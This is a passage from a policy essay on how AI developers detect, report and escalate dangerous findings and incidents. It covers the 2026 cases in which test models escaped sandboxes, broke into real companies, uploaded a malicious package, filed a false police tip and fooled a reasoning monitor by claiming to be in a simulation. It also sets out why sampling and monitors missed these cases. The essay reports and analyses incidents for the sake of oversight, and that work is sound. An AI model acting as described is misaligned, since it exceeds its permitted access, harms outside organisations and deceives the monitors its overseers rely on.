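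Supporters of telling the leader reply that keeping the leader uninformed leaves the same choice to companies. The developer already knows what its model can do, has competitors of its own and may decide to build a more capable version without asking anyone. If there were a 90% chance that someone would run an equally dangerous program anyway, only a tenth of the added risk would be due to the warning. The warning would then do more harm than good only if its chance of starting a race were above 1 in 20.

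The reply is strongest for findings about loss of control. A model that might ignore its owner's instructions makes a poor weapon, so a leader has less reason to want one, unless the leader believes the government's own engineers could fix it. For a finding about hacking or biological weapons, it would again help to tell a legislature or an independent agency too, because either could object to a secret program. The notice can also leave out the method of attack, since a president can decide whether to restrict a model without knowing it.

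### What the leader already believes

The same warning can affect two leaders differently, or the same leader differently from one month to the next. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord with AI companies, and in early October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

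These statements do not flatly contradict each other, since someone could dismiss human extinction as a hoax and still want guardrails against hackers. Trump also made them in public during an election season, so they may not show what he believed or what he would have done with a confidential finding. But a developer with the hypothetical result would probably have expected a cooler reception in mid-September than in early November, even though the evidence about the model would have been the same.

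Suppose one leader thinks that 5% of developers' alarming findings reflect a real danger, and another thinks that 50% do. A government laboratory then repeats the test and gets the same result, which is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the first leader's estimate that the danger is real should rise from 5% to about 34%, and the second's from 50% to about 91%. Even after this strong evidence, the first leader is less convinced than the second was before it.

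A developer can get evidence from someone the leader trusts. For example, a leader who suspects AI companies of exaggerating may believe the National Security Agency. The developer could also phrase the decision to suit the leader, such as by asking Trump for a temporary restriction on one model instead of a regulation. But this can easily become telling leaders what they want to hear. Requiring every company to use the same fixed form for every leader would make that harder to do.

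### A notice of about 100 words

A fixed form should begin with a number, because readers disagree about what words mean and tend to read "unlikely" as "never". It should give the range of the testers' estimates and describe the evidence on a separate line, so that nobody mistakes a precise figure for a reliable one. Ford's experience suggests putting the dissent in writing before any meeting. The form should state the decision in its own sentence, with a deadline and the reason for it.

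For the invented finding, suppose that the main danger is the model escaping the company's control, and that the company plans to give more employees access on Friday. Its notice might read:

> We estimate a 0.1% chance (1 in 1,000) that a model our staff already use will escape our control and cause a catastrophe within a year. Our three testers' estimates range from 0.01% to 2%. The evidence is weak because it comes from 40 test runs that no outside team has repeated. One tester suspects a fault in the test setup, and another wants us to stop using the model now. We need your decision by 6 p.m. Friday, when 2,000 more employees get access. Should we suspend the model for the two weeks the National Security Agency needs to repeat the runs? If the result recurs, we will switch the model off.

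The percentages are easy to compare, whereas a hurried reader could mistake "1 in 50" for a smaller risk than "1 in 1,000". The last sentence answers Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. It also follows Neustadt and Fineberg's recommendation to separate the two decisions, since the president can agree to a two-week suspension without deciding the model's future.

Readers could fairly object that this company should suspend the model itself instead of asking a president to share the blame. But the president may still have to arrange the government's tests, and other developers may be running models with the same fault. If the company had already suspended its own model, it could use the notice to ask whether to warn those developers.

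The notice is short enough for a president to read in under a minute, so no one needs to summarize it. Aides should be free to attach comments but not to change the text. Otherwise an aide could change "0.1%" to "a slight chance", and the president, like Kennedy, would not see the number.

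## Whether developers find and report problems in time

Every reporting rule depends on the developer noticing the danger. Yet developers overlooked several of the 2026 incidents for months. Those incidents should have been easier to spot than a slight chance of catastrophe, because they had already happened and had left records inside the companies.

### The dates of the 2026 incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems.

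In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company and find hidden text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection had been left open in a test environment run with an outside partner. In one case, a model copied login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

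In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January. Its first search had relied on AI agents, which missed a set of test runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The October disclosures concerned milder events. The test model that filed visa applications sent one in May and 19 in August. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic notified the police on October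 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The State Department heard the next day and the Super Intelligence Force the day after that, according to Curi and colleagues.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When those affected heard | When government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January | August | By September 9 | No date given | September 9 |
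| Anthropic, first three intrusions | From April | July 24 | July 27, except one organization it could not reach | No date given | July 30 |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | State Department October 8; Super Intelligence Force October 9 | October 9 |
| Anthropic, false police tip | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | Police October 7; White House by October 9 | October 9 |
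| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 19 | July 20 | EU authorities, no date given | July 21 |

Meta and Google had similar cases, reported by CNN in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and The Indian Express in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly identified incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. At least one developer started looking only because a rival had disclosed an incident.

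In one case, government testers found the problem in their own test, so they could report it without waiting for Anthropic. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during the test. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online profiles to pressure the person in charge of it.

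### Most of the delay came before any deadline would start

California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines both start when the developer discovers an incident, not when the incident occurs. In the delays below, "late September" is taken to mean September 21 to 30.

| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | Share of the delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
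| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days | Over 80% |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | About 97% |
| Anthropic, visa application in May | 113 to 152 days | 8 to 17 days | 87% to 95% |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 65 to 74 days | 7 to 16 days | 80% to 91% |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 days from the first theft of server credentials | 1 day | About 90% |

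A computer program sent police false information about a murder, and they waited 81 days to hear about the tip. A strict deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, would have made little difference. The police would have heard 4 to 13 days sooner, still more than two months after the program sent the tip. Hoefer notes that they criticized the delay in both detecting and reporting it.

These comparisons are hypothetical because most of the events probably fell outside the state laws. California officials said even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting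 rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI used only internally.

For the invented finding, if the test records that point to the danger go unread for three months, a catastrophe is about thirty times as likely during that wait as during a 72-hour reporting period.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Anthropic had been monitoring its employees' use of AI agents more closely than its tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes that this monitoring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

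Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three intrusions involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A company that checks a random 5% of its transcripts has a 95% chance of missing an intrusion that happened in a single run, even if the check never makes a mistake. It has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of missing the intrusion that spanned four runs.

Neither of the two victim organizations that Anthropic could reach in July had detected the break-in. Hugging Face did notice an attack and announced it on July 16, four days before learning from OpenAI whose agents were responsible.

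Automatic monitoring could shorten these delays, but monitors can err when they rely on a model's own account of its actions. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulated environment.

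OpenAI staff saw the warning signs but did not recognize what they meant. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The board was a service meant for installing software, where agents had been leaving one another notes. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on July 7. By July 11 the agents were stealing credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

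The leaders who handled the July alert did not understand the message board's significance. As with Challenger's O-rings, the people with the authority to stop lacked information that others in the organization had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company "missed and failed to act on" the signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

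Any deadline that starts with discovery must specify whose discovery counts. If a 15-day deadline had run from the team's observation in late May, OpenAI would have owed a report around June 10, a month before the breach. But no outsider was known to have been harmed by then, so only a rule that covered near misses or failures of control would have required the report. If the deadline runs from when senior managers understand the problem, a company that is slow to inform them gets more time to report.

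Reports written quickly can also misjudge the cause. In its July 30 report, six days after identifying the intrusions, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It withdrew that judgment on September 9. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and attributed them to its wish to disclose quickly. An official who read only the first report would have learned the main facts correctly but been given a wrong and reassuring explanation. This supports the European approach of a quick first notice followed by updates. It also suggests that the first notice should either leave out the diagnosis or mark it as a guess.

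### The cases missing from the record

Nobody can calculate what share of problems developers report without knowing how many go unreported. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether the company had told any government body. He also asked for its rules on when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and report it to the government. In a follow-up letter on September 2, Casar (2026) wrote that the company's reply did not fully answer his questions. The count he requested would have given outsiders a first idea of how many cases they never hear about.

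The known delays are also probably shorter than the true average, because the record includes only incidents that someone has found. As of July 31, Anthropic had three known intrusions, and the longest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January case, which went unnoticed for at least six months, was missing from that count because it was the hardest to find.

When people run a model on their own computers, the company that trained it has no transcripts to search and so can't notice problems. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting that doesn't depend on the developer.

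Findings are harder to study than incidents because a tester's suspicion may exist only in a conversation, while a break-in has a date, a victim and usually a log. The intrusions offer one clue about how developers treat early evidence. Anthropic had already published milder examples of both problems, including a case in which Mythos Preview recklessly searched for users' passwords, but its tests before release did not show that the behavior could be this severe. The company had evidence of the tendency but no estimate of the risk to report to anyone.

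### Whether a finding has reached the top

No developer is publicly known to have taken an uncertain catastrophic finding to a president or prime minister. A private conversation might never become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it has never happened.

The release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 comes closest to a case of a developer telling a head of government about a low-probability catastrophic finding. Anthropic briefed senior officials beforehand about hacking skills it had already observed in its own tests. The officials had to judge what attackers might do with such a model, not whether a doubtful test result was real. The published accounts also don't mention anyone from Anthropic telling Trump in person.

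In June, a much weaker finding reached the White House from another company, Amazon. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with cybersecurity safeguards, on June 9, and Amazon's researchers then found a way to make the model look for security flaws. The finding alarmed people in the White House, who took drastic action very quickly, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS. Anthropic's models were offline by June 15, when Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described the dispute.

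Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. In a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, it said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but many cybersecurity experts who saw Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted, Ramkumar said. A person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

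In the Fable 5 case, a warning reached top officials within days, probably helped by Amazon's existing contact with Bessent, which suggests that officials don't always suppress warnings on the way up. The case also shows that a fast warning can do harm when top officials hear that a safeguard has failed without a clear account of how much the failure matters. Axios' sources blamed the outcome partly on personal hostility between the company and the administration, so the same evidence might have led to a milder response if the relationship had been calmer.

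### How a candid report becomes evidence

A developer that reports a problem honestly may create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. To win a negligence claim in the United States, a victim normally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is much easier with proof that it knew of the danger. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. Federal rules stop plaintiffs from citing later repairs as proof of negligence, but many courts still admit the investigation that led to the repairs.

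A plaintiff can learn from OpenAI's report that an internal team saw unauthorized internet access in late May. Without the report, a lawyer might need months of demands for internal documents to find that out. Anthropic listed several precautions that could have prevented its intrusions, and wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A defense lawyer would have deleted that sentence, but engineers are right to approach fixes this way, because looking for someone else to blame gets in the way of repairs.

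The notice for the invented finding would be even riskier for the company, because it records that one tester wanted the company to stop using the model. If the company kept using the model and a catastrophe followed, the notice would prove that managers had heard the objection. A prompt warning could also help the company as evidence of care, but only if the company then responded sensibly.

The size of this legal risk is uncertain. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, but that legal experts doubt this law is strong enough. Courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the business using an agent should pay. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main federal hacking law requires proof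 of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent acted on its own.

Two proposals in Congress would change what a company risks by reporting a problem. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so an honest account of which limits failed would be damaging. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A company would then have less reason to hide what its engineers knew, because liability would no longer depend on their care, but more reason to hide that its model was involved at all.

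Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company $20 million in claims and fines. If it stays silent, it has a 10% chance of being found out and paying $50 million. The expected cost of silence is $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would say nothing. The government could change that decision by cutting the cost of reporting below $5 million, raising the penalty for concealment above $200 million, or raising the chance of discovery above 40%. Some of the victims had noticed nothing, which suggests that the chance of discovery is often low and that silence is tempting even under a law with heavy fines.

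### The November advice on liability

The Super Intelligence Force threatened unspecified consequences in October. A month later, it tried to encourage reporting by advising federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to an administration official's account relayed on the news page of Emergent, a software vendor. Officials told the agencies that their existing standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. They suggested explicit limits, which could last beyond the first year.

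Emergent's account gives conflicting dates for the meeting, so its details should be treated with some caution. If the account is broadly right, the protection is narrow. An agency might not follow the advice, and advice to federal regulators can't stop a victim or a state attorney general from suing. Emergent also doesn't say whether the limits would apply to the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

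Reporting the hypothetical finding would probably earn no protection, because it is not a security incident. So a company could receive more protection for reporting that its model had broken into a hospital's computers than for reporting a small chance that it might. A 12-month limit also suits incidents better than findings. If a company reports a danger in the eleventh month and the harm comes in the fourteenth, it may be unclear whether the protection still applies.

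### What aviation offers the person who reports

The aviation industry learned the value of protected reporting from a crash. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

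The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

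Pilots can also avoid a penalty by reporting a violation to NASA within 10 days. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it will normally waive the penalty, as long as the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots have a good reason to report, because an air traffic controller may have seen the mistake on radar. In terms of the earlier calculation, reporting does a pilot less harm, and the chance of discovery stays high.

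AI developers could copy the neutral recipient and the waiver, but the anonymity would be much harder to reproduce. A pilot who files a report is one of hundreds of thousands. A report that a leading developer's test model had filed 20 visa applications could come from only about half a dozen companies, and the details would quickly identify which one. Anonymity would work better for individual employees at a large company, but it would hardly protect the three testers in the invented case.

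Aviation's protection is also meant for people who made an honest mistake, whereas an AI developer decides as a company whether to keep running a risky model, and profits if it does. A waiver for the company should therefore cover the mistake and the report, but not a decision to keep running the model despite the risk. Aviation regulators also added protected reporting to mandatory accident reporting. A government that offers developers leniency without a statute requiring them to report would have only the protected reporting.

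### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

- Make developers report near misses.
- Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to tell whose AI agent did something.
- Specify which records developers must keep.
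- Test "safe harbor" arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have made the most difference in 2026. While OpenAI was training and testing a model it never meant to release, its agents reached the internet without permission, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. A duty to report near misses from such work would have given OpenAI's responders a reason to find out what the message board was. Better attribution might have helped Hugging Face, which announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

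Rules on keeping records matter because developers may not find a problem until months after it happens. Anthropic found the January intrusion about seven months later, only because it still had the transcripts. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer to delete old test records after 90 days, and under that policy the evidence of this incident would have been gone before anyone looked.

Independent investigators can also find what a company has missed, and they have less reason to prefer a reassuring explanation. The January case came to light because Anthropic was preparing records for METR. But investigating every minor escape would be expensive, so GovAI limits this requirement to sufficiently serious events. Someone would have to decide which events qualify, probably before the cause was clear.

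None of the seven, as GovAI summarizes them, would require a developer to search its records regularly. Anthropic's first search took two days and found three intrusions, the earliest about three months old. Suppose a law required such a search at the end of every month and notice within 72 hours of any discovery. If the July search had found the false tip, the Philadelphia police would have heard about it by August 3, after 16 days instead of 81. The same search could also find the odd test runs behind a low-probability finding, but someone would still have to recognize that they mattered.
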